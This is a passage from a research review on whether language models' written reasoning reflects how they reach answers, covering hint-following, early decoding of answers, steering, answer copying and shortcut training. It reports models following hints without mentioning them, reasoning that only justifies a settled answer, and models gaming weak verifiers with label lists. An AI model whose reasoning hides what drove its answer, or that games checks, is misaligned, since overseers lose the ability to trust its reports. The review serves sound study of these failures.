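Arcuschin and colleagues counted a question and its reversed version as an unfaithful pair if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 points and the errors matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Using probes, they found part of the leaning in the activations before the reasoning began. However, they note that reversing a question may change which facts a model recalls. Those facts could lead to the wrong answer even if the model had not settled on a conclusion in advance.

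### What an omission leaves open

The same uncertainty applies to hints. A hint may settle the answer before the first reasoning step, or it may influence the steps, which then lead to the answer. Either way, the reasoning may not mention the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for the first case by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking the model for an answer. If the answer stops changing early, the remaining sentences were probably post-hoc.

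*Thought Branches* (2025) gives evidence of the second case. The researchers took reasoning in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it, and pasted longer and longer pieces of it into a prompt that had no hint. The longer the piece, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. Models also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when they had a hint, which suggests that hints make them less likely to reconsider.

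Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written depends on the model. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) tracked models' confidence in the answer suggested by a hint as their reasoning progressed. In models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, reasoning that didn't mention the hint often guided the model towards the hinted answer. In reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, confidence in that answer was usually high from the start, even when the reasoning mentioned the hint.

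### Decoding an answer before the first step

To look for a settled answer directly, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, examined models' activations before they had written anything. They used five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four kinds of yes-or-no question:

- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima with an iPhone
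- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sports is plausible
- whether a conclusion follows from a description of how three objects are ordered

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At the final colon, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction between questions the model went on to answer yes and those it went on to answer no. They used 500 examples per task to compute it and another 500 to test it. The two answers appeared in random order as options A and B, so the direction could not simply represent a letter.

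They also tested whether the models needed their reasoning. They took 50 correct responses per model and task, and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with an edited version that pointed to the opposite answer. These are averages over the five models:

| Task | Accuracy gained by writing steps | AUROC before the first step | Answers changed by removing the steps | Answers changed by misleading steps |
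|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Social judgements | −0.2 points | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 9.4 points | 0.910 | 24% | 36% |
| Logic | 9.7 points | 0.748 | 6% | 32% |

The eventual answer was easiest to decode in advance on the two tasks where writing steps barely helped. This pattern holds across tasks but not across models. On the logic task, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from writing steps, going from 65.4% to 89.6%, but its answers were also the easiest to decode in advance (AUROC 0.878).

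The anachronism results show that an answer can be present before the reasoning is written and still change afterward. Removing the reasoning rarely changed the answer, but misleading reasoning usually reversed it.

### Steering the answer

Cox and colleagues then added the answer direction to the activations at every token after the prompt, pushing towards the wrong answer on questions the model had got right. For comparison, they also added random directions of the same length at right angles to the answer direction. The answer direction changed more answers than the random ones in every combination of model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random directions affected them less.

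Random directions still changed many answers. The share generally levelled off at around half, as it would if the model were guessing between two options. Stronger pushes also produced more responses with no readable answer.

An AI judge checked the reasoning that led to the changed answers. Some of it was coherent but started from a false premise. For example, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer about a sports sentence. In other responses, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Of 200 judged responses sampled at random, 108 had both faults, 47 had only a false premise, and 40 had only a conclusion that didn't follow. The judge passed the other five as sound, although their answers were wrong. When it judged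 the same responses again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label.

Cox and colleagues consider whether steering changed the answers simply by damaging the model's reasoning. They argue that, if so, steering in random directions should have worked as well, and that a model needs intact reasoning to choose a false premise that supports a particular conclusion. This is convincing for the Messi example, but over half of the sampled responses had both faults, so damage probably played some part.

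Alternatively, steering may have changed the content of the reasoning, which then changed the answer. The limes example is evidence against this, because the written premises supported the original answer. In other cases, false premises could still have produced the new answer.

The researchers acknowledge a third possibility, that steering may have affected the choice of answer directly instead of changing an earlier commitment. They kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, and stopping the steering before that point would test this. They also doubt that the direction represents "my answer is yes". It may represent a general concept, such as implausibility, that determines the answer to a particular question.

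A model may also settle on an answer early without using a shortcut. It can recognise at once that an iPhone doesn't belong in the Second World War, which is the right reason to call a sentence that puts one there anachronistic. Cox and colleagues planted no cues, so their experiment tests when the answer forms, not whether the model has a sound basis for it.

### Do reasoning models also decide early?

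The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. The AUROC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random directions did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models rely more on the written steps to reach their answers.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written depends on the question the model is asked. They tried three ways to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the first part of the reasoning. A probe predicted the answer from the combined activations of all the tokens so far, a forced-answer test made the model answer immediately, and a second language model read the reasoning so far and reported any answer it indicated.

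On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the reader's did was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

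Ordinary linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance in this study, so they missed the early answers that the combined probe found.

Models' decisions about what action to take can also form early or late. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) decoded whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any tokens. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning. In contrast, *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model whose decision was barely decodable for most of its reasoning. The AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters, about the same as the 0.631 for a text-only baseline, and rose to 0.976 at the end. By then the activations may contain information copied from the reasoning, so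 a probe at the end can't show that the decision came before the reasoning.

### Early confidence as a sign of a shortcut

To connect early answers with shortcuts, researchers need to know which responses relied on a cue. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* does this for three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, using three types of cue in maths problems:

- An explicit hint told the model that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number.
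- A hidden hint gave the right answer as the question's index number. The models learned to use it through reinforcement learning.
- A flawed grader accepted any answer divisible by 5 during reinforcement learning, as well as the right one.

The coding versions were similar, except that the hidden hint was the solution at the start of the prompt and the flawed grader accepted any answer containing a "2".

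The researchers identified shortcuts with the removal test described earlier. In the hint experiments, they asked the question again without the hint, and for the flawed grader, they checked the same answer with a correct one.

They then ended the reasoning after each step, made the model begin its answer, and measured its confidence as

C = Σ p(i) log p(i),

where p(i) is the probability of token i coming next. C is 0 when the model is certain and −0.69 when it is evenly split between two tokens. The area under the curve of C over the course of the reasoning gives one score per response, which is high if confidence rises early.

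Shortcut responses tended to have higher scores. The table compares how well the scores identified shortcuts across the three models with how well GPT-4o did by reading the written reasoning. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that are flagged, and a perfect F1 is 1.

| Task and cue | AUROC of early confidence | F1 of early confidence | F1 of GPT-4o |
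|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, explicit hint | 0.78 to 0.83 | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.66 |
| Maths, hidden hint | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.89 to 0.90 | 0.59 to 0.62 |
| Maths, flawed grader | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.60 to 0.62 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.64 to 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.63 |
| Code, hidden hint | 0.69 to 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Code, flawed grader | 0.70 to 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.38 to 0.52 |

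Easier questions are unlikely to explain the higher confidence in the hint experiments. The shortcut responses came from questions the model got wrong without the hint, so its early confidence on them should have been lower. Asking the models how confident they were was a poor way to detect shortcuts. In one test with explicit maths hints, the AUROC was 0.283, which means the model usually reported less confidence when it had taken a shortcut.

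However, a model can also be confident early without taking a shortcut. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers early without any planted hint, probably because it could recall them. A detector tuned on hard maths problems could therefore flag many sound answers to easy questions. The detector also worked less well on models that had only begun to exploit a hidden hint.

A shortcut can also take effect late in the reasoning. One model trained with hidden hints received a problem without a hint and correctly calculated that 39 students took only maths. It then wrote that 28 was a more fitting answer for this type of problem, and gave 28 instead.

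### Tasks that require written steps

On some tasks, a model can't settle the answer in advance because it can't work the answer out without writing. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) gave 25 open-weight models a list of swaps between four boxes, each containing a letter. The models had to state where every letter ended up. With 24 possible arrangements, a random guess is right 4.2% of the time.

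The largest model, Qwen3 14B, was almost always right when it wrote out the arrangement after each swap, even with 24 swaps. Without written steps, the 12 models that could do the task reasonably well averaged 4.1% accuracy on problems with four or more swaps. They solved some two-swap problems this way, and accuracy on these rose from 9% in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest.

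Xin then replaced the arrangement in one written step with a different valid one and let the model continue. The two smallest Qwen3 models gave the answer implied by the edit 16% and 18% of the time, compared with 97% and 100% for the two largest. Much of this difference reflects ability, since following an edit requires being able to track the boxes. But larger models still followed edits more often on problems where the original steps were correct. Models returned to the true arrangement at most 6% of the time. At 4 billion parameters and above, base and instruction-tuned versions differed by at most 3 percentage points on problems with correct original steps, so instruction tuning does not seem to be the cause.

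Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern on ordinary benchmarks. They altered one step of reasoning that had led to a right answer, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. Gemma 2 9B then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its accuracy without the change was lower on the benchmarks where the change caused more errors, at 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively.

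The maths edits changed numbers or operations, while the others changed text, so Jia and Mu also tested each type of edit on the other kind of task. Text edits led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases on the school maths problems, while number edits did so in 64.5% on harder arithmetic. The difference therefore came mainly from the task rather than the type of edit.

A model that recovers from an edit to its reasoning may not have settled its answer beforehand. In a school maths problem, the original numbers are still in the prompt, so the model can recalculate the altered step, but in the box task it would have to redo every earlier swap without writing anything down. An answer that changes may also have been settled beforehand. Cox and colleagues could decode answers about anachronisms almost perfectly in advance, yet misleading reasoning reversed most of them.

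These results are consistent with each other if they depend on whether the model can reach an answer without writing out its reasoning. It often can when the question calls for recall or a quick judgement, but not when the question requires a long series of dependent steps. A hint changes this by supplying an answer the model would otherwise have to work out. That would explain why early confidence is a useful warning sign in difficult maths but not in a test of recall.

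As models improve, they can also complete longer tasks without written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that frontier models can complete tasks more than three minutes long this way with 50% reliability, and that this length has doubled about every 373 days. Xin's models had at most 14 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so larger models may be able to track more swaps internally.

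### How can a model learn to skip its steps?

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic problems with one written step. All calculations were modulo 97. For example:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

A model can get 96 from the written step or directly from the original problem. The researchers call these stepwise and skip-step reasoning. To see which one a model used, they replaced the first number in the step and checked whether the answer changed.

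They also added errors to the training data, replacing a number in some problems and the first number in some steps, at separate rates, while always keeping the original right answer. When they corrupted 1% of problems and 10% of steps, the model first relied on the step, then became uncertain whenever the step and the problem disagreed, and finally ignored the step. With the error rates reversed, it kept relying on the step. With 10% errors in both, it remained in the uncertain phase.

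Training thus favoured the more reliable source, much as in Ye and colleagues' model of a core feature and a cue, but it also favoured the simpler calculation. When the steps contained few enough errors, the model kept using the steps even if the original problem was slightly more reliable, because finishing from a step takes one operation instead of two. When the researchers made the original problem harder, the model began skipping steps only at a higher error rate. Skipping a step isn't in itself a shortcut here, since the model still calculates the answer from the numbers that determine it.

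In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added a cue. The problems had the form (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c, modulo 38, and the cue was a c value of 0, 2 or 19, which makes an answer of 0 more likely. From early in training, replacing the written step changed fewer answers on problems with the cue than on the full test set. They concluded that the cue encouraged the model to skip the step.

The arithmetic could also explain why the model keeps its answer. When c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains. A random replacement also leaves the correct result unchanged half the time when c is 19, and about 5% of the time when c is 2. If the three values are equally common, a model that always follows the step would keep its answer on about 52% of the problems with the cue, compared with about 8% of all problems. To show that the cue causes skipping, the test would have to count only replacements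 that change the correct result.

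## Can written reasoning create or remove a shortcut?

Written reasoning could remove a shortcut by making a model work through the core feature before it answers. It could also create one, because each written step is new text that may contain a cue. As with hints, the way to test whether a shortcut depends on the written steps is to change only those steps. Many studies instead compare prompts, reasoning lengths or training methods, and these comparisons change much more than the steps.

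### Step-by-step prompts on conflict sets

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight language models on whether one sentence follows from another. They asked for the answer directly, added three worked examples, or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Three of their test sets came from HANS, the conflict set described earlier. In the hardest, the second sentence is a complete clause from the first, as in "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" and "The student waited". These are the scores on pairs where the clause doesn't follow, for which guessing between the two labels would score 50%:

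| Model | Direct answer | With worked examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 47.2% | 30.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.2% | 9.3% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9% | 48.0% | 58.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 34.9% | 1.6% | 25.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.8% | 12.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.4% | 33.1% | 34.1% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 14.6% | 0.0% | 28.0% |

Step-by-step prompts raised accuracy on conflict pairs from 52.0% to 57.2%, averaged over the eight models and three HANS sets. Nearly all of that gain came from Llama 2 13B, and accuracy fell in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and set. Yuan and colleagues nonetheless conclude that such prompts notably reduce reliance on shortcuts.

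That model's gain is misleading because the model lost its bias without getting much better at the task. When asked directly, it almost always answered "follows" if the second sentence was an unbroken stretch of words from the first. Step-by-step prompts raised its accuracy on conflict pairs from 6.0% to 56.8% but lowered its accuracy on the other pairs from 99.7% to 52.5%.

GPT-4's improvement on the clause set is more convincing, because its accuracy on pairs where the clause does follow stayed at about 96%. But on the set with unbroken stretches of words, its accuracy on conflict pairs fell from 73.5% to 61.3%.

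Written steps can also express the shortcut. Gemini Pro had to judge whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" implies that the professor recommended them. It wrote that the two sentences were syntactically identical and answered yes. The researchers didn't edit such steps, so the false step may have caused the wrong answer or only justified it.

### Reasoning models and longer reasoning

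Later models that reason at length before answering still take shortcuts. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on plausible and implausible sentences with nested clauses. It includes reasoning in which Gemini relied on plausibility instead of grammar.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking models with instruction-tuned ones on six benchmarks. The thinking models had a lower shortcut rate on MathVista, a test of maths with pictures (23.2% against 49.3%), but a higher one on visual puzzles (52.7% against 43.1%). The paper measured these rates by classifying responses rather than by removing a cue.

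Longer reasoning can also lead models to focus on the wrong features. In one task from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predict students' grades from records of their habits. Hours of study predict grades well, but when some models reasoned for longer, they gave more weight to features such as sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict less. Without worked examples, several models showed no clear trend on this task. The paper counts a trend only if the typical prediction error changes by more than 0.05 and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

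*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was also associated with failure on questions about what characters believe or want. Models often started from the answer options and worked backwards to justify one. Having them reason to a conclusion first, then match it to the options, helped them avoid wrong answers.

Both studies show that the amount or order of a model's reasoning can affect its use of a cue. Neither result comes from replacing one step while holding everything else fixed, so it remains unknown which steps are responsible.

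### Copying the last number

In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 500 school maths problems. Liu edited the steps in each model's own correct solutions, pasted the edited solutions back as the start of the model's response, and added the marker that introduces the final answer. The model then had to write only the answer.

| Text before the answer marker | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
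|---|---|---|---|
| Original solution | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong numbers in the steps, right final number | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Wrong numbers throughout | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Right steps, wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Right steps, cut off before the answer appears | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No steps | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The set of problems varies slightly between rows. Gemma had trouble with the pasted format, which explains its low score even with the original solution.

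Liu calculates how much accuracy depends on the right answer being present in the text as

(B − A) / C,

where A is accuracy with wrong numbers throughout, B is accuracy when only the right answer is kept, and C is accuracy with the original solution. For Qwen, this is (100 − 7.9) / 100, or 92%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 89% to 92% for the three models, although Llama's figure rounds to 88%.

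This share alone doesn't prove that the models use a shortcut. A correct calculation normally ends with its answer, so copying the last number is a sensible way to finish. A model that followed every step would also give a wrong answer if all the numbers were wrong.

The fourth and fifth rows are better evidence. When the steps were right but the final number was wrong, Qwen copied the wrong number 92.4% of the time. When the text stopped before the answer, Qwen solved 39.9% of the problems. It could complete some calculations from the steps, but usually didn't when there was a number to copy. About three quarters of the problems that the models solved from the unfinished text needed only one more operation.

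Qwen and Llama were also more likely to repeat a wrong number when the text presented it as the answer. Liu added a wrong number after a complete, correct solution. When the added text called it the answer, Qwen gave that number 89.3% of the time and Llama 87.7%. With the number alone, the rates were 44.8% and 26.0%, and after the word "Note" they were 20.6% and 33.9%. A model might reasonably treat the added answer as a correction, so this test is harder to interpret than the one that replaces the original final number.

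When the models wrote their own solutions, their final answers matched the last number in the reasoning at least 96% of the time, and at least 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu takes the second figure as further evidence of copying. But a model that miscalculated would also end its reasoning with the wrong result and then repeat it as its answer.

The edits change the answer while the model and the question stay the same, so this shortcut depends on the written text. The tendency to copy is in the weights and already existed after pretraining. Among the base models, having the right answer present raised Qwen's accuracy by 73.0 points and Gemma's by 33.5. It raised Llama's by 97.5 points when the prompt included four worked examples. Instruction tuning increased Gemma's gain to 54.3 points.

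Larger models were more selective about which numbers they copied. Qwen 7B copied a wrong number 9.5% of the time, and Llama 8B did so between 4.5% and 31.7% of the time. Training on a stronger model's reasoning helped less than greater size did. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs still copied wrong numbers 70.6% of the time.

### Cues that appear only in the reasoning

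Liu's models already had a habit of copying. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, tested whether models learn new shortcuts from cues that appear only in the written steps. They trained small six-layer transformers from scratch to evaluate expressions such as

add(square(double(2)), 1)

modulo 10. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16 (or 6 modulo 10), and adding 1 gives 7.

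One version of the model could read all the earlier steps. The other, a recursive model, solved each part in a separate context that contained only that part. The researchers built six training sets in which a cue in the full reasoning always agreed with the final answer. For example, an intermediate result deep in the calculation had the same value as the answer. The recursive model couldn't see these cues. In the test problems, the cues no longer agreed with the answers.

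| Cue in the written steps | Full reasoning, training-like problems | Full reasoning, cue broken | Recursive, cue broken | Full-reasoning model follows cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate result equal to the answer | 100% | 7.0% | 87.3% | 92.7% |
| Hidden intermediate number | 99.7% | 0.3% | 86.0% | 99.3% |
| Combination of distant results | 100% | 10.3% | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| Combination of results near the answer | 100% | 1.0% | 99.7% | 79.7% |
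| Combination weighted by position | 100% | 14.7% | 97.0% | 69.7% |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100% | 9.7% | 99.7% | 90.3% |

Yang and colleagues explain this by the length of the rule that a model has to learn. Copying a number takes a shorter rule than evaluating nested functions, and both rules fit the training data. They prove that if a learner finds a rule for the full reasoning text that is shorter than any rule for the separate parts, it must fail on some part when that part appears alone, even though it got the same part right within the full text in training.

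With enough data, the recursive and full-reasoning models both reached nearly perfect accuracy on problems like those in training, so the recursive model isn't just better at arithmetic. But even without planted cues, the full-reasoning model did much worse when the reasoning was longer than in training. When it was 25% to 50% longer than the training limit, the full-reasoning model got 24.5% right and the recursive model got 99.3%.

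The test uses new expressions with new reasoning. Replacing only the cue in an existing solution would show its effect more directly. Still, the wrong answers usually match the cue, and hiding the cue during training prevents most of them. Here, the written steps supplied the cue, and training taught the model to use it.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning can favour a shortcut even when the model must write out its reasoning. In the theory-of-mind study mentioned earlier, *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, a response earned one point for the right format and one for the right answer. A correct answer in the right format earned both points whether the reasoning behind it was sound or nonsense.

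The shortcut-prone training stories came from a set called ExploreToM, and the questions with more layers of belief came from another, Hi-ToM:

| Training | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, Hi-ToM | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Imitation of answers | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
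| Reinforcement, without reasoning | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

The models' scores on Hi-ToM fell by almost the same amount whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. But Hi-ToM has its own shortcut. Giving the object's location at the moment the outermost character leaves correctly answers about 95% of its questions. The lower scores are therefore a poor measure of reasoning about beliefs, though they show that what the models learned from ExploreToM didn't transfer.

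Reasoning did help on OpenToM, a better dataset in which the researchers found no simple shortcut. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 89.1% after reinforcement learning with reasoning, 78.7% after reinforcement learning without it, and 83.1% after imitation. The data therefore mattered more than whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, state the problem mathematically. Let C be the core feature, S the cue and R the reward. If S already predicts the reward so well in training that C adds nothing, then

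R ⊥ C | S,

which means that R is independent of C once S is known. A representation containing only S can then earn as much reward as one containing both. The theory assumes that S is easier to learn and that training prefers features that are easier to learn, so these assumptions do much of the work.

They also derive a lower bound on the error of a model that relies only on S:

error ≥ (1 − η)δ.

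Here η is the share of test problems on which the shortcut works, and δ is the smallest average error on the rest. If the shortcut works on 80% of problems and the error on the others is at least 0.5, the overall error is at least 0.1. More training data of the same kind won't lower this bound, but examples that break the correlation can stop the model from relying only on S.

To fix this, they propose rewarding each reasoning step. They compared answer-only and stepwise supervision on 472 maths problems and on versions of them with changed rules, such as doing addition before multiplication.

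| Model | Answer only, usual rules | Answer only, changed rules | Stepwise, usual rules | Stepwise, changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.0% | 38.1% | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.2% | 43.6% | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Models supervised only on their answers often restated the new rule and then calculated in the usual order. Models supervised on each step clearly did better, but the comparison doesn't include scores from before this training. The habit of multiplying first came from earlier training, so answer-only rewards may have strengthened it or left it in place. The researchers also didn't edit the written steps to see whether the answers changed.

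*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tests the reward more directly. It gave models logic puzzles in which they had to find a general rule from examples. A model can satisfy a weak checker by listing the right label for each example, but such a list fails when the objects are renamed. GPT-5 models and OLMo 3, which had learned from automatically checked answers, produced these shortcuts, but the GPT-4 family and Ministral did not. The shortcuts were concentrated at high reasoning budgets, and 458 of the 498 occurred in the harder half of the difficulty levels.

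The paper then compared training runs that differed only in the checker. The weak checker led to shortcuts, and a checker that also tested renamed versions removed the incentive for them. This is good evidence that the reward can create a shortcut. It doesn't show that the shortcut depends on the written steps, since a model could learn to produce the list with or without them.

Even a reward that accepts only right answers can't ensure valid reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a Qwen3 4B base model with answer-only rewards and tested it on competition maths. With up to 64 attempts per problem, the model found a right answer to a much larger share of problems than it solved with valid reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that the written reasoning may not affect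 the answer.

### Finding shortcut examples from their gradients

Stepwise rewards need someone or something to check each step. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative called shortcut-aware reasoning training (SART), which looks for training examples likely to teach shortcuts. It uses each example's gradient, which gives the direction in which the example pushes the model's weights.

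SART calculates two numbers for each example. A is the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient on a separate validation set, where the shortcut doesn't determine the answer. R is the share of the gradient's size that comes from the answer tokens instead of the reasoning tokens. With the paper's settings, the shortcut score is

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5),

and the example gets a weight of e^(−3S) in training. If A is −0.1 and R is 0.8, then S is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the weight is about 0.12. An example with A above 0.3 and R below 0.5 keeps its full weight.

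SART also edits the gradients of suspicious examples. When R is high, it halves the part that comes from answer tokens. When A is low, it removes the part that lies along the validation gradient. This makes sense if the two gradients point in opposite directions, but if A is between 0 and 0.3, SART removes the part of the update that would have helped on the validation set.

The tests used a model with 3.2 million parameters and three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to say whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether a is at least 5. The shortcut rule governed 70% of the training examples and the true rule 30%. These are averages over the three tasks:

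| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on conflict cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Removing examples on which the model is very confident | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| Removing examples estimated to be harmful | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| SART | 92.5% | 87.9% |

The improvement is large, but SART was no better at identifying shortcut examples than the method of removing confident examples, with an F1 score of 0.64 compared with 0.69. SART also had 500 validation examples that all followed the true rule. Fine-tuning directly on those examples would be a useful comparison, since a small balanced set was enough to correct many of the image classifiers discussed earlier.

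Another doubt is that SART may have worked partly by discounting wrong labels, which is easier than finding correctly labelled examples that encourage a shortcut. If the shortcut rule set the labels of 70% of the training examples, some of those labels were wrong by the true rule. For a = 6 and b = 2, the shortcut gives "yes", but the correct label is "no" because the sum is only 8. Cao and colleagues don't edit the model's written steps at test time, so their results concern how training creates a shortcut, not whether the shortcut depends on the written reasoning.

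### Reasoning in hidden vectors

COCONUT, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, replaces written reasoning steps with hidden vectors that the model feeds back into itself. Comparing it with written reasoning can show whether a shortcut requires text. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models to use each kind of reasoning. They then replaced a model's reasoning on one MMLU question with its reasoning on another.

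| Model | Written steps: accuracy before and after swap | Written steps: answers changed | Hidden vectors: accuracy before and after swap | Hidden vectors: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

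The written steps strongly affected the answers, while the hidden vectors had little effect. But the models had learned to use the vectors on logic puzzles, so they may not have learned to use them for MMLU's broader questions.

Zhang and colleagues also planted a shortcut in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. While training Llama 3 8B with COCONUT, they preceded each question with a passage that was related to the right answer but didn't state it. The trained model scored nearly 100% when the passage favoured the right answer, 13% with no passage, and almost 0% when the passage favoured a wrong answer. A model trained without these passages scored slightly above 60% in all three tests.

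In the first round of training, the model wrote out its steps, and the wrong passage accounted for about 20% of its errors. From the second round on, when hidden vectors began to replace the steps, the figure was nearly 100%. The researchers attribute the increase to the hidden vectors, but by then the model had also seen the planted passages twice as many times. Training another model for as long with written steps would separate the two explanations.

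Changing the passage changes the answer, so the model uses the cue. The swap test casts doubt on whether the cue acts through the hidden vectors, since swapping them had so little effect on MMLU. The model may instead take the answer directly from the passage. Testing this would require swapping the vectors in the HotpotQA model while keeping the passage fixed.

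## How much of an apparent shortcut is due to the wording of the prompt?

A model that follows a misleading cue under one instruction may ignore the same cue when the instruction is reworded. Researchers who try only one version can't tell how much of the shortcut depends on the wording.

In the HANS sentence pairs, for example, the cue is the overlap in words between the two sentences. The wording is the phrasing of the question in the prompt, such as "Does the second sentence follow from the first?" or "If the first sentence is true, must the second be true?"

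An instruction that stays the same for every question gives no information about which answer is right, so it can't be a cue itself. But it can change how much the model relies on a cue, and it can raise or lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to cues.

Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, make a similar distinction for prompts that contain worked examples. They separate tendencies a model brings to any prompt, such as preferring the first answer option, from shortcuts it picks up from the examples. If the answer in every example comes from the start of the passage, for instance, the model might then look only there. They add that the existing tendencies may make such shortcuts easier to pick up, so the wording and the cue can interact.

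### How large are wording effects?

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of formatting alone. Their method, FormatSpread, generates prompts that differ only in details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". The spread for a task is

max m(p_i) − min m(p_i),

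where m(p_i) is the model's accuracy with format p_i.

Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Formatting could also change which model looked better. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points with one format, the other model won by at least 2 points with a different format 14% of the time.

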